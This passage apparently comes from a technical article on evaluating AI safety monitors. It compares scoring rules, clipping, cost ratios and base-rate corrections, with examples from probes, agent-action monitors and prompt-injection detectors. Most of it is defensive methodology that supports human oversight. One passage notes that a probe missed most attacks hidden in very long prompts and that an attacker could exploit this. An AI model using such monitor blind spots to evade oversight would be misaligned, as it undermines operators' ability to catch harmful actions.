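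Every proper score is a weighted average of the heights of this curve. If one monitor's curve is never above another's, that monitor does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, each monitor does better under some proper score that puts most of the weight where that monitor's curve is lower.

The check only requires comparing the two curves at and just below each score that one of the monitors gave. The gap between the curves jumps only at those scores and follows a straight line in between.

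As an invented example, take 10 attacks and 990 harmless cases. A bold monitor gives nine attacks a score of 0.9 and the tenth a score of 0. A cautious monitor gives all ten attacks 0.3. Both give every harmless case 0.01, so their false alarms are always the same. Their misses are:

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Bold monitor's misses | Cautious monitor's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | Above 2.3 | 1 | 0 |
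| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.11 to 2.3 | 1 | 10 |
| Above 0.9 | Below 0.11 | 10 | 10 |

The curves cross at a threshold of 0.3. The cautious monitor is better for operators who consider a missed attack more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and probably everyone who runs an AI monitor does. Yet the bold monitor has a much better Brier score. Its penalties on the ten attacks total 1.09, compared with 4.90 for the cautious monitor, because the Brier score puts 60% of its weight on thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9.

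Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for artificial data that Merkle and Steyvers built to mimic their ten forecasters. Forecaster 3's curve was never above those of forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5's was never above that of forecaster 10. In the other 42 of the 45 pairs, neither forecaster was better throughout. Forecaster 3 had the lowest curve over a wide range of thresholds, but forecaster 9 was best from 0.02 to 0.04, which corresponds to cost ratios of about 24 to 49.

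A curve can be lower everywhere on a test set by luck. Ehm and colleagues also compared two sets of forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from a statistical model based on interest rates. The survey had the lower average cost at every threshold, but the 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds. These bands apply to one threshold at a time, so they don't give a confidence level for the whole curve.

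The thresholds that matter most for monitors would be squeezed into the left-hand edge of the diagram on an ordinary axis. Plotting against the log-odds of the threshold spreads them out. The area under the curve is then the log loss, while on an ordinary axis it is half the Brier score.

### A single score of zero

If a monitor gives one attack a score of exactly 0, its average log loss is infinite, however well it does on everything else. A score of exactly 1 for a harmless case has the same effect. Merkle and Steyvers cite two opposing views of this sensitivity. The economist Reinhard Selten considered it a defect, because a forecaster can never recover from one such mistake. David Johnstone counts it as an advantage, because log loss matches the fortunes of a gambler with logarithmic utility, who is ruined by betting everything against an outcome that then happens.

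A missed attack rarely resembles that kind of ruin. The passwords are worth the same to the thief whether monitor B's score was 0.0001 or 0.000000001. The lower score adds to the log loss only because it would lead operators who consider a miss even worse, relative to a false alarm, to miss the theft too. If no operator would act as though a miss were as bad as 10,000 false alarms, no operator's threshold lies between those two scores, and the extra penalty doesn't correspond to any real decision.

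The extra penalty makes more sense if the operator combines scores from several monitors, because one monitor's confident miss can then cancel another's correct warning. For example, if the system averages the monitors' log-odds, scores of 0.99 and 0.01 combine to 0.5, but 0.99 and 0.0001 combine to 0.09.

Zeros can also arise for reasons unrelated to confidence, as with METR's zeros for unread transcripts. A monitor that writes whole percentages may give 0 to anything it considers less than half a percent likely. Rounding can also turn a continuous score into exactly 0 or 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, a logit difference above about 17 produces a score of exactly 1.

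### Clipping and its consequences

The usual remedy is clipping, which means replacing every score below a small value ε with ε, and every score above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. The log loss is then finite, but ε can decide the ranking. For the bold and cautious monitors, the total log loss on the ten attacks is:

| Clipping value ε | Bold monitor | Cautious monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
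| 0.000001 | 14.8 | 12.0 |

The ranking flips when ε is about 0.000015. Even when ε is 0.0001, a single attack accounts for 91% of the bold monitor's total log loss. If an evaluator sets ε to 10^−15 just to avoid an error message, each attack scored zero adds a penalty of 34.5. In a test with 1,000 cases and one attack, that penalty would be more than four times the total log loss of a monitor that gave every case 0.001.

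Flores and colleagues show that clipping scores to a range from a to b ranks monitors in the same order as averaging their costs over only the thresholds in that range. Setting ε to 0.001 therefore ignores any operator who considers a miss more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse. Their result subtracts the penalty that perfect scores would get after clipping, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every monitor on the same cases. Their printed formula for log loss has its sign reversed.

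This gives the evaluator a principled way to choose ε. If the highest cost ratio that anyone would defend is 10,000, the lower limit should be about 0.0001. The evaluator should set ε before seeing the results, report it and check whether the ranking changes at nearby values. Clipping leaves the score proper but no longer strictly proper, because every monitor score below the limit gets the same penalty. The clipped score therefore can't distinguish missed attacks that a monitor scored just under 0.0001 from those it scored far lower.

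Even when clipped at a sensible limit, log loss can rank monitors differently from how the operator would. At a cost ratio of 100, the cautious monitor is plainly better, but log loss with an ε of 0.0001 gives the bold one a better score. This is because log loss includes the thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, and lowering the limit doesn't remove them.

### Other remedies

Some zeros come only from rounding. With a readout such as Ferrao and Kumar's, the evaluator can avoid clipping them by computing the log loss directly from the logits. For a logit difference d, the loss is ln(1 + e^−d) on an attack and ln(1 + e^d) on a harmless case, so a difference of −30 on an attack gives a loss of about 30. One case can still add an enormous penalty, though, and an untrained model's logits may not be meaningful as probabilities.

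Asking a monitor for more decimal places also removes some scores of exactly zero, though the extra digits may carry no information. The evaluator should report how many transcripts the monitor couldn't read and score them according to what the operator would do with them. If they would go to a human reviewer, the evaluator shouldn't score them as if the monitor had been nearly certain they were harmless. Leaving out every case with an infinite penalty would be worse, because it would remove the monitor's most confident mistakes from the evaluation.

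Mistakes in the labels are harder to fix. If a harmless step is mislabelled "attack", a monitor that correctly gives it a probability of 0.0001 receives a penalty of 9.21 under log loss and at most 1 under the Brier score. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted every step after an agent's first harmful one as an attack, and some of those steps could look innocent on their own. An evaluator who uses log loss on such data should read the cases with the largest penalties before trusting the average. There are usually few of them, but the evaluator should check them for every monitor in the comparison, or the corrections will favour whichever monitor was checked.

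The Brier score's upper limit is also useful for statistical guarantees. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies language models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. It computes an upper bound on a judge's average penalty on new cases, which holds with 95% confidence if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The method requires a penalty between 0 and 1, so it works for error rates and Brier scores but not for unclipped log loss. With an unbounded penalty, one very rare case could raise the true average by any amount without appearing in the test set. The method would work for clipped log loss divided by its maximum, −ln ε. However, a smaller ε would weaken the guarantee in the original units, and the guarantee would not reflect how far below ε a missed attack's score had been.

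## Building the cost of a missed attack into the score

Log loss gives the same penalty, 9.21, to an attack scored 0.0001 and a harmless action scored 0.9999. An operator who considers a missed attack as bad as 1,000 false alarms may want a score that reflects this. The common shortcut is to multiply the log loss on attacks by a constant k, which makes misses count for more but also rewards monitors for overstating the probability of an attack.

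### Multiplying the penalty on attacks

Suppose an action has probability q of being an attack and the monitor gives it a score of p. The expected penalty is

−kq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Its slope is zero when kq(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, so the best report is

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q).

In other words, the monitor does best by multiplying the true odds by k:

| True probability q | Best report, k = 100 | Best report, k = 1,000 |
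|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

If one in 1,000 actions is an attack and k is 1,000, a monitor that correctly gives every action 0.001 has an average penalty of 6.91, while one that gives every action 0.5 has an average penalty of 1.39. A developer using this metric would therefore pick the monitor that overstates the risk 500-fold. Switching to the Brier score doesn't help. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) shows that the same formula holds for any smooth, strictly proper score.

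*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that a proper score for forecasts stops being proper when the evaluator multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. The extreme case is to judge forecasts only on disasters, as the public tends to do after one. In the paper's simulation, a forecast that was always 2.5 standard deviations too high had a log loss of 5.90 over all outcomes, against 1.22 for a perfect forecast. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, it had the lower loss, 1.88 against 2.30. A company that judged its monitors only on the attacks that had hurt it would make the same mistake.

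### When weighting is acceptable, and how to undo it

An inflated score can still support good decisions. A score of 0.5 under weight k corresponds to a true probability of 1/(k + 1), which is the best alarm threshold when a missed attack is k times as bad as a false alarm. A developer can therefore train a monitor with weighted losses and raise alarms at 0.5. But it would be a mistake to read 0.5 as an even chance of an attack, or to average it with another monitor's calibrated probability.

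Solving the formula for q recovers the honest probability:

q = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

If the monitor outputs a logit difference, the correction is to subtract ln k, or 6.91 when k is 1,000. Caplin and colleagues tested the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which had a pneumonia label. They trained three models, with missed pneumonia weighted equally, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1 against false alarms. Only the equally weighted model gave calibrated scores without correction, but the formula brought the other two close to calibration. The formula works only if training has come close to minimising the weighted loss. It doesn't apply to a monitor that a developer has only prompted, because no k was used to train it.

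Weighted training may also produce a worse monitor. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared training on a 99-to-1 loss with training on an ordinary loss and adjusting the scores afterwards. On the pneumonia task, adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every run and at every stage of training, even though the other method trained on that loss directly. Adjusting afterwards also did better on a second image benchmark. They suggest that the weights push most predictions so high that the model gains little by telling moderately suspicious cases apart. Two image tasks don't settle what happens with AI monitors, but a developer should at least try the unweighted version.

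If a monitor reports honest probabilities, an evaluator can use the same conversion, replacing each p with kp/(kp + 1 − p) before applying the weighted loss. The combined score is strictly proper, because an honest monitor now gets the lowest expected penalty. But the score still has no upper limit, and it gives more weight to cost ratios far above k than to k itself.

Unlike weights for the cost of a missed attack, weights that correct a test set's artificial mix of attacks and harmless cases let a monitor score best by reporting the probabilities that are right for deployment.

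### Asymmetric rules that stay proper

In 1994 Robert Winkler proposed a way to make a score asymmetric without rewarding exaggeration. His motive, as *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice* (2016) recounts, was that a forecaster who knows nothing about a case need not think it has a 50% chance. Winkler's method starts from a baseline r, such as the base rate, and measures each report against it. With L as the original penalty, the new one is

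(L(p) − L(r)) / T,

where both penalties are for what actually happened. T is the baseline's penalty on an attack if p is at least r, and its penalty on a harmless case if p is below r. Reporting the baseline always costs 0, and a perfect report earns −1. Starting from the Brier score with r = 0.01, the penalties are:

| Score | Penalty if an attack | Penalty if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | −1 |
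| 0.0001 | 197 | −1.00 |
| 0.001 | 179 | −0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.74 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.02 |

The rule now penalizes a confident miss almost 200 times as heavily as a confident false alarm. A monitor still can't improve its expected score by exaggerating, because the rule stays strictly proper for any constant baseline if the original was. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) uses this result to compare forecasters over time. The rule works by shifting weight to low thresholds. It puts 99% of its weight on thresholds below 0.01, where the Brier score puts only 1%. Because it spreads that weight evenly, it still barely distinguishes an attack scored 0.0001 from one scored 0.

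MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, suggests a simpler rule for forecasters of rare disasters. An earthquake forecaster who reports p gets a payment of 1 − p, plus ln p (a negative number) if an earthquake happens. This is the rule with α = 0 and β = 1 in Buja and colleagues' family, written as a reward. Suppose the right forecast is usually one in a million. A forecaster who reported one in ten instead would lose a tenth of the usual payment every time, but if an earthquake struck, the logarithmic penalty would be 2.3 instead of 13.8. The rule has no fixed cost ratio, so it suits an evaluator who has no particular operator in mind.

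Some scoring rules penalize misses more than false alarms only because attacks are rare. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) derives a rule that gives a penalty of 1 − π for an attack scored at or below the base rate π, and π for a harmless case scored above it. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for a miss is 999 times the penalty for a false alarm, the same ratio that Peirce's measure implies. The rule is proper, but the ratio doesn't reflect how much harm a missed attack would do, and an attack scored 0.0009 gets the same penalty as one scored 0.

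### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit uses the operator's own costs by dividing the false alarms by the cost ratio and subtracting the result from the attacks caught. A decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, plots net benefit against the alarm threshold c. At each point, the cost ratio is (1 − c)/c, and the catch rate and false-alarm rate are measured at that threshold. The plot also shows the net benefit of flagging everything and of flagging nothing, two policies that need no monitor. A monitor is useful to an operator only if it beats both at that operator's threshold.

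Van Calster and colleagues work through an example with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries considered risk thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable for advanced surgery. This means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations for each correctly treated cancer at the 5% threshold, and up to 1.5 at the 40% threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. The gain is equivalent to treating about 14 more cancers per 1,000 patients with no more unnecessary operations. It is small for a model with an AUROC of 0.91 because almost half of these patients had cancer, so operating on everyone was already a good policy.

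Net benefit uses the scores as probabilities without correcting them, so it also penalises poor calibration. The tumour model underestimated risk, and 23% more patients had cancer than it predicted. At the same ratio, Van Calster and colleagues found that expected cost was lowest with a threshold of 6% instead of 10%.

For AI monitors, the more demanding rival is usually flagging nothing. The two versions of Claude Code's monitor have fixed error rates, so each has a single net benefit at a given ratio. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the figures per 1,000 actions are:

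| Cost ratio | Flag nothing | Filter alone | Filter plus slower check | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −7.56 | 0.43 | −98.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.79 | −8.99 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Below a ratio of about 91, the filter alone is worse than having no monitor. Above about 13,900, an operator would do better to block every action, which amounts to not using the agent.

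### Scores for a plausible range of thresholds

A decision curve doesn't name a winner when the curves cross. The Brier score does, but Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that it gives weight to cost ratios no clinician would accept. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation with a million cases, a fifth of them positive. They then added a Brier score that averages only over thresholds from 5% to 20%. Some of the results were:

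| Simulated test | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Brier score for 5% to 20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Overestimates risk | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Calls everyone positive | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the test that severely underestimates risk above the one that overestimates it, which is wrong for anyone with a low threshold. The restricted score corrects this, ranking the tests almost exactly as net benefit at 5% does, except that it ranks calling everyone positive lower because that policy has no net benefit at 20%. Assel and colleagues were therefore right about the ordinary Brier score, but their objection doesn't apply to proper scores in general.

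The restricted score is the usual penalty on clipped scores, minus the penalty that a perfect score would get after the same clipping. For log loss with a range from 0.0001 to 0.1, a perfect score on an attack becomes 0.1. The penalty for an attack is therefore

−ln p + ln 0.1 = ln(0.1 / p),

and the penalty for a harmless case is −ln(1 − p) + ln 0.9999. The range covers cost ratios from 9 to 9,999.

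| Monitor's score | Penalty if an attack | Penalty if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or higher | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 4.61 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0001 or lower | 6.91 | 0 |

Any attack scored at or below 0.0001 receives a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.91, even if the score was exactly 0. A confident miss is therefore heavily penalized but can't make the average infinite. For the stolen passwords, monitor B receives the full penalty of 6.91 and monitor A receives none, because every operator in the range would have raised an alarm at A's score of 0.4.

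Exaggerating the risk no longer lowers the expected penalty either. In the group where one action in 1,000 is an attack, the expected penalty is 0.0055 for a score of 0.001 and 0.105 for a score of 0.5.

The upper limit matters as much as the lower one. Log loss clipped at 0.0001 ranked the bold monitor, which scored nine attacks at 0.9 and one at 0, above the cautious monitor, which scored all ten at 0.3. With the upper limit of 0.1, the bold monitor's total penalty on the attacks is 6.91 and the cautious monitor's is 0. The cautious monitor now ranks higher, as it does for every operator in the range.

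A restricted Brier score would be a poor choice for a range this wide because it weights thresholds evenly, which puts 90% of the weight between 0.01 and 0.1. When an attack's score drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the restricted Brier penalty rises by only 12%, while the restricted log loss triples.

Restricting the range of thresholds can reverse a ranking on real data too. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast-cancer risk, one of which they had adjusted for a decision threshold of 2%. The adjusted model was the worst by ordinary log loss, at 0.193 against about 0.155 for the others. It was the best when the score covered only the range between the two published tamoxifen thresholds, 1.66% and 3%, at 0.0123 against 0.0153. Moving these limits moderately didn't change which model scored best.

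A score restricted to a narrower range is useful because it measures the right decisions, but an evaluator shouldn't expect it to need fewer attacks. In simulations where one of two forecasts was exactly right, Lerch and colleagues found that ordinary log loss identified the right one at least about as reliably as scores that focused on extreme outcomes, and sometimes much more reliably.

### Google DeepMind's weights for Gemini

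Some developers weight error rates at a chosen threshold instead of probabilities. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These monitors read users' prompts rather than an agent's actions, but the trade-off is the same. The test data included five sets of attacks, two sets of harmless prompts about security that resemble attacks, and two sets of ordinary traffic. The published figures correspond to averaging the error rates within each group and then computing

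(5 × miss rate + 2 × false-alarm rate on hard prompts + 50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic) / 57.

Google DeepMind's formula weights the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. A missed attack still counts for far more than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and nearly all prompts are ordinary. Suppose that 10 of every million prompts are attacks. Raising the ordinary false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds about 10,000 false alarms. This changes the score as much as raising the miss rate by ten points, which means missing one more attack. One missed attack therefore counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, it would count as much as about 100.

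Similarly, hard prompts get a low weight because they make up a small part of traffic. Kramár and colleagues also consider an occasional false alarm on such a prompt acceptable.

They had first given misses a weight of 1. They changed it to 5 after seeing that the resulting thresholds let through too many attacks, and they published both sets of results. The appendix with the original weights shows that the choice changed the ranking considerably. The ranks below come from 16 classifiers under the final weights and 15 under the original ones:

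| Classifier | Average miss rate, weight 5 | Weighted error and rank, weight 5 | Average miss rate, weight 1 | Weighted error and rank, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 11.5% | 2.04% (1st) | 11.5% | 1.32% (8th) |
| 20-head attention probe with rolling averages | 20.6% | 2.74% (7th) | 29.9% | 0.87% (1st) |
| Plain attention probe | 35.9% | 3.53% (9th) | 44.2% | 0.94% (3rd) |
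| Linear probe with averaging | 58.8% | 6.18% (13th) | 79.1% | 1.63% (9th) |

The researchers chose new thresholds for the probes under each set of weights, which gave the probes more misses but fewer false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers only yes or no, so it had no threshold to adjust and its error rates stayed the same. Part of its fall is therefore due to its yes-or-no output. The gaps among the top seven under the original weights are too small to mean much, but Flash's error is well above theirs.

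The plain attention probe came third under the original weights despite missing 92% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Those attacks were one of five sets that together had a weight of 1 out of 53, so missing nearly all of them added only 0.35 percentage points to the weighted error. A 0.37-point rise in the ordinary false-alarm rate would have added as much. An attacker who noticed the gap could send long prompts, so evaluators should report the miss rate for each kind of attack beside the weighted average.

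The metric varied even within this project. An automated search for better probe designs used the largest of several weighted errors as its target, with a weight of 200 on ordinary false alarms and 4 on misses. The appendix uses the same 50-to-1 ratio, but the researchers later abandoned that ratio for the main results.

### Setting a cost ratio when the harm is unknown

A review takes a known amount of time, but the harm from a missed attack may range from a nuisance to a catastrophe. Suppose a review costs $20, and 99% of missed attacks do $1,000 of damage while 1% do $10 million. The average damage is about $101,000, so the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a review is about 5,050. If only 0.1% of missed attacks were that severe, the ratio would be about 550. The ratio depends mostly on the rarest attacks, for which evidence is hardest to find.

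An operator who has to act without knowing how much harm a missed attack would do should use the average ratio, because expected loss rises in proportion to the average harm. Averaging a score over a range of thresholds is suitable when several operators with different ratios will use the monitor, or when one operator will know more by the time they set the threshold.

The score also depends on which cost is held fixed. The restricted scores of Flores and colleagues fix the cost of an undetected case and vary the cost of an alarm, which makes sense when patients agree about death but differ about side effects. With AI monitors, the cost of an alarm is usually better known. If the evaluator fixes that instead and keeps the same range and spread of ratios, the penalty for an attack scored p becomes 1/p − 10, with p again limited to between 0.0001 and 0.1. An attack scored 0.01 then receives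 a penalty of 90 and one scored 0.0001 receives 9,990, while the largest penalty on a harmless case is about 7. The rule is still proper, but the highest ratios now dominate the score, so the evaluator needs a good reason for where the range ends.

It is often easier to find the ratio at which the ranking changes, then judge whether the true ratio is above or below it. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that check the tool calls of agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses. Professional penetration testers labelled 4,897 calls, of which 7.7% went beyond what the client had allowed. The paper recommended GLM-5.2 for operators who care about cost, as it caught 87% of violations and half of its alarms were correct. It recommended Claude Opus 4.8 for operators who cannot tolerate a violation, as it caught 94% and 39% of its alarms were correct.

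Caldwell and colleagues state no cost ratio, but their figures imply two break-even points. Opus becomes the better choice once a missed violation is worse than about 9 false alarms. Once it is worse than about 180, having people check every call would be better than relying on Opus, which misses 6% of violations. An operator who cannot tolerate a single violation should use neither monitor on its own. These break-even points hold only at the test's base rate. If one call in 1,000 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, the first would rise from about 9 false alarms to about 760.

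An evaluator can report results over a range by listing each monitor's expected cost at ratios of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, together with the break-even points and the costs of flagging everything and of flagging nothing. A restricted log loss can summarise the range in one number, but it hides any change within the range in which monitor has the lower expected cost. An evaluator who changes the range after seeing the results should report them under both ranges, as Kramár and colleagues did with their weights.

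## Correcting scores for how rare attacks are in deployment

When the base rate changes, the break-even points between monitors shift, and probabilities calibrated at the old rate become wrong. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. In the test sets that included both normal and anomalous cases, 16% to 86% were attacks or other anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. Probabilities learned from such data are far too high for real traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

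Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless cases. The monitor gives a score of 0.9 to 90 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless cases. Attacks make up 90% of this group, so 0.9 is the right score. In deployment the monitor reads a million actions, 1,000 of them attacks. If the same share of each kind gets a 0.9, that group will contain 90 attacks and 9,990 harmless actions. Only about 0.9% of those 10,080 actions are attacks, so the right score for them is about 0.009.

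### The correction in odds

The general formula is simplest in odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.9 has odds of 9. Bayes' rule is then

odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the share of attacks that get this score divided by the share of harmless cases that get it, here 9% / 1% = 9. The odds of an attack before seeing the score are 1 on a balanced test set and 1/999 when one action in 1,000 is an attack. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 9 on the test set and 0.00901 in deployment, which correspond to attack probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0089.

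For a score s from a test set with base rate π₀, the corrected odds at a deployment base rate π are

s / (1 − s) × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

| Calibrated score on a balanced test set | Corrected score when 1 in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0089 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 |

Correcting a monitor's logit difference from a balanced set means subtracting ln 999, or 6.91. Correcting for a training loss that weights attacks 1,000 to 1 requires subtracting almost the same number, because balancing the data has the same effect as weighting the attacks.

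*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives case-control studies as an example of the problem. Researchers in these studies choose how many sick and healthy people to include, so the proportions differ from those in the population.

An evaluator who doesn't know the deployment base rate can estimate the constant from data. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) picks the constant that makes the average corrected score in a labelled pilot sample equal the sample's share of positive cases, then keeps it fixed. This works for common medical outcomes but is harder for attacks. If one action in 1,000 is an attack, a pilot of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no attacks, in which case no finite constant fits.

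The correction never changes the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect AUROC or which runs a review team reads first. It matters when an operator sets a threshold based on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, combines the score with another probability, or compares monitors by log loss or the Brier score.

### What has to stay the same

The correction assumes that attacks look the same in evaluation and deployment, that harmless cases do too, and that only their proportions differ. Statisticians call this label shift. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for many diagnoses, because a disease produces much the same signs whether it is common or rare.

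*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested this idea on a detector whose precision was 100% in a pool where every case was genuine and 91% in a pool where 82% were. In a third pool, where only 10.5% of cases were genuine, its precision was 18.3%. The average from the first two pools, 95.5%, would have been far too high an estimate, while Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%. However, that prediction used the catch rate measured in the third pool, so it mainly tested whether the false-alarm rate carried over.

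For AI agents, the harmless cases are the more obvious worry. One detector tested by Abbasi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks. With the base rate held at 2%, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. A developer who knew the exact base rate could still misjudge precision by a factor of three.

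The scores can also change when the underlying model is updated, even if the traffic stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied probes that flag harmful prompts to a language model. Shire and Kim kept the probes, thresholds and prompts fixed and replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in the 18 main comparisons. If such a probe caught 90% of attacks before and after the update, and one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the share of alarms that were real attacks would fall from 8.2% to 0.6%.

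The harmless half of the assumption is fairly easy to check. When 99.9% of deployment traffic is harmless, the distribution of its scores is almost exactly that of harmless cases, so a developer can compare it with the scores of harmless test cases without labelling any traffic. Developers have no comparable check for attacks. If real attacks are subtler than the synthetic ones in the test set, their likelihood ratios are lower, and adjusting for the base rate won't fix that.

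### How harmless cases dominate the average

Without the correction, even log loss can favour a monitor that misses everything. Suppose a useful monitor gives a score of 0.95 to 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless cases, and 0.05 to all the others. On a balanced test set these scores are perfectly calibrated. A blind monitor gives every action 0.0001. These are their total penalties under log loss for 1,000 actions, of which one is an attack:

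| Monitor | 999 harmless actions | One attack (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, uncorrected | 198.3 | 0.2 | 198.5 |
| Useful, corrected | 1.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Always 0.001 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Blind (always 0.0001) | 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |

The uncorrected monitor is about 21 times worse than the blind one, because small penalties on 999 harmless actions add up to far more than the penalty for one confident miss. A score of about 0.0092 on each harmless action would outweigh the 9.2 for the missed attack. This heavy penalty is appropriate if the operator takes the uncorrected scores literally, since doing so would raise a great many false alarms. But the comparison is unfair if the operator intends to correct the scores or only wants to rank the actions. After correction, the useful monitor has the lowest total loss.

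The ranking reverses on the balanced test set, where the uncorrected monitor has an average log loss of 0.20 and the blind monitor has 4.6. An evaluator who tested only on that set would pick the right monitor, but might then deploy it with scores that are far too high.

### Separate classes, a stated base rate or a range

The most transparent remedy is to report the average penalty on attacks and the average penalty on harmless cases separately. Neither average depends on how many attacks or harmless cases the test set contains, so good results on many harmless cases can't mask poor results on a few attacks.

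A low pooled calibration error can hide large errors on attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. On documents containing scams and misinformation, one detector, Prompt-Guard-2, had a pooled error of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so a detector that scored every document zero would have had a pooled error of 0.072. Biswas also proves that m confident misses in a test set of N cases add at most m/N to the pooled error, and this limit approaches zero as attacks get rarer.

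However, the attack-only error is easy to misread. It measures how far the average score on attacks falls below 1. The corrected monitor in the table is perfectly calibrated for deployment, but its attack-only error would be 0.98 because it correctly gives most attacks a score of about 0.019. Biswas's other measure, the average of 1 − p over missed attacks, stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three detectors. It could not have fallen below 0.97, because the detectors' thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and a missed attack must score below the threshold.

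Separate averages also don't always show which monitor is better overall. In the table, the corrected monitor is better on attacks and the blind one is better on harmless actions.

Reweighting to a stated base rate π combines them into one number:

π × (average penalty on attacks) + (1 − π) × (average penalty on harmless cases).

Weighting the cases in a balanced test set gives the result the test would have shown with the right proportions. For a target of 1 attack in 1,000 cases, each attack gets a weight of 0.002 and each harmless case 1.998. The evaluator should correct the scores to the same base rate before computing the penalties. If the evaluator kept the scores corrected for 1 in 1,000 and changed only the weights, the blind monitor would rank above the useful one once attacks were rarer than about 1 in 5,500. If the evaluator also corrected the scores for the new base rate, the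 useful monitor would still rank higher. Readers who expect a different base rate therefore need the individual scores as well as the published class averages.

Precision can be calculated from just the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict harmful behaviour, reports precision at a stated deployment base rate instead of the precision on its own test set. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that the base rate is rarely known exactly and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. With a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision is 47.6% if 1% of cases are attacks and 8.3% if 0.1% are.

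Flores and colleagues average over the range instead. The evaluator chooses a lower and an upper limit for the base rate and spreads the weight evenly over its log-odds, so that about half the weight between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 lies above 1 in 1,000. With the cost ratio fixed, each base rate implies a different threshold on the balanced score. An alarm is worthwhile when the likelihood ratio is at least the slope of the equal-cost lines, (1 − π) / (π × cost ratio). For a cost ratio of 100:

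| Base rate | Lowest likelihood ratio worth an alarm | Same threshold as a balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99 | 0.99 |

Averaging over base rates therefore amounts to averaging over thresholds. Flores and colleagues derive a clipped log loss that computes this average in one step.

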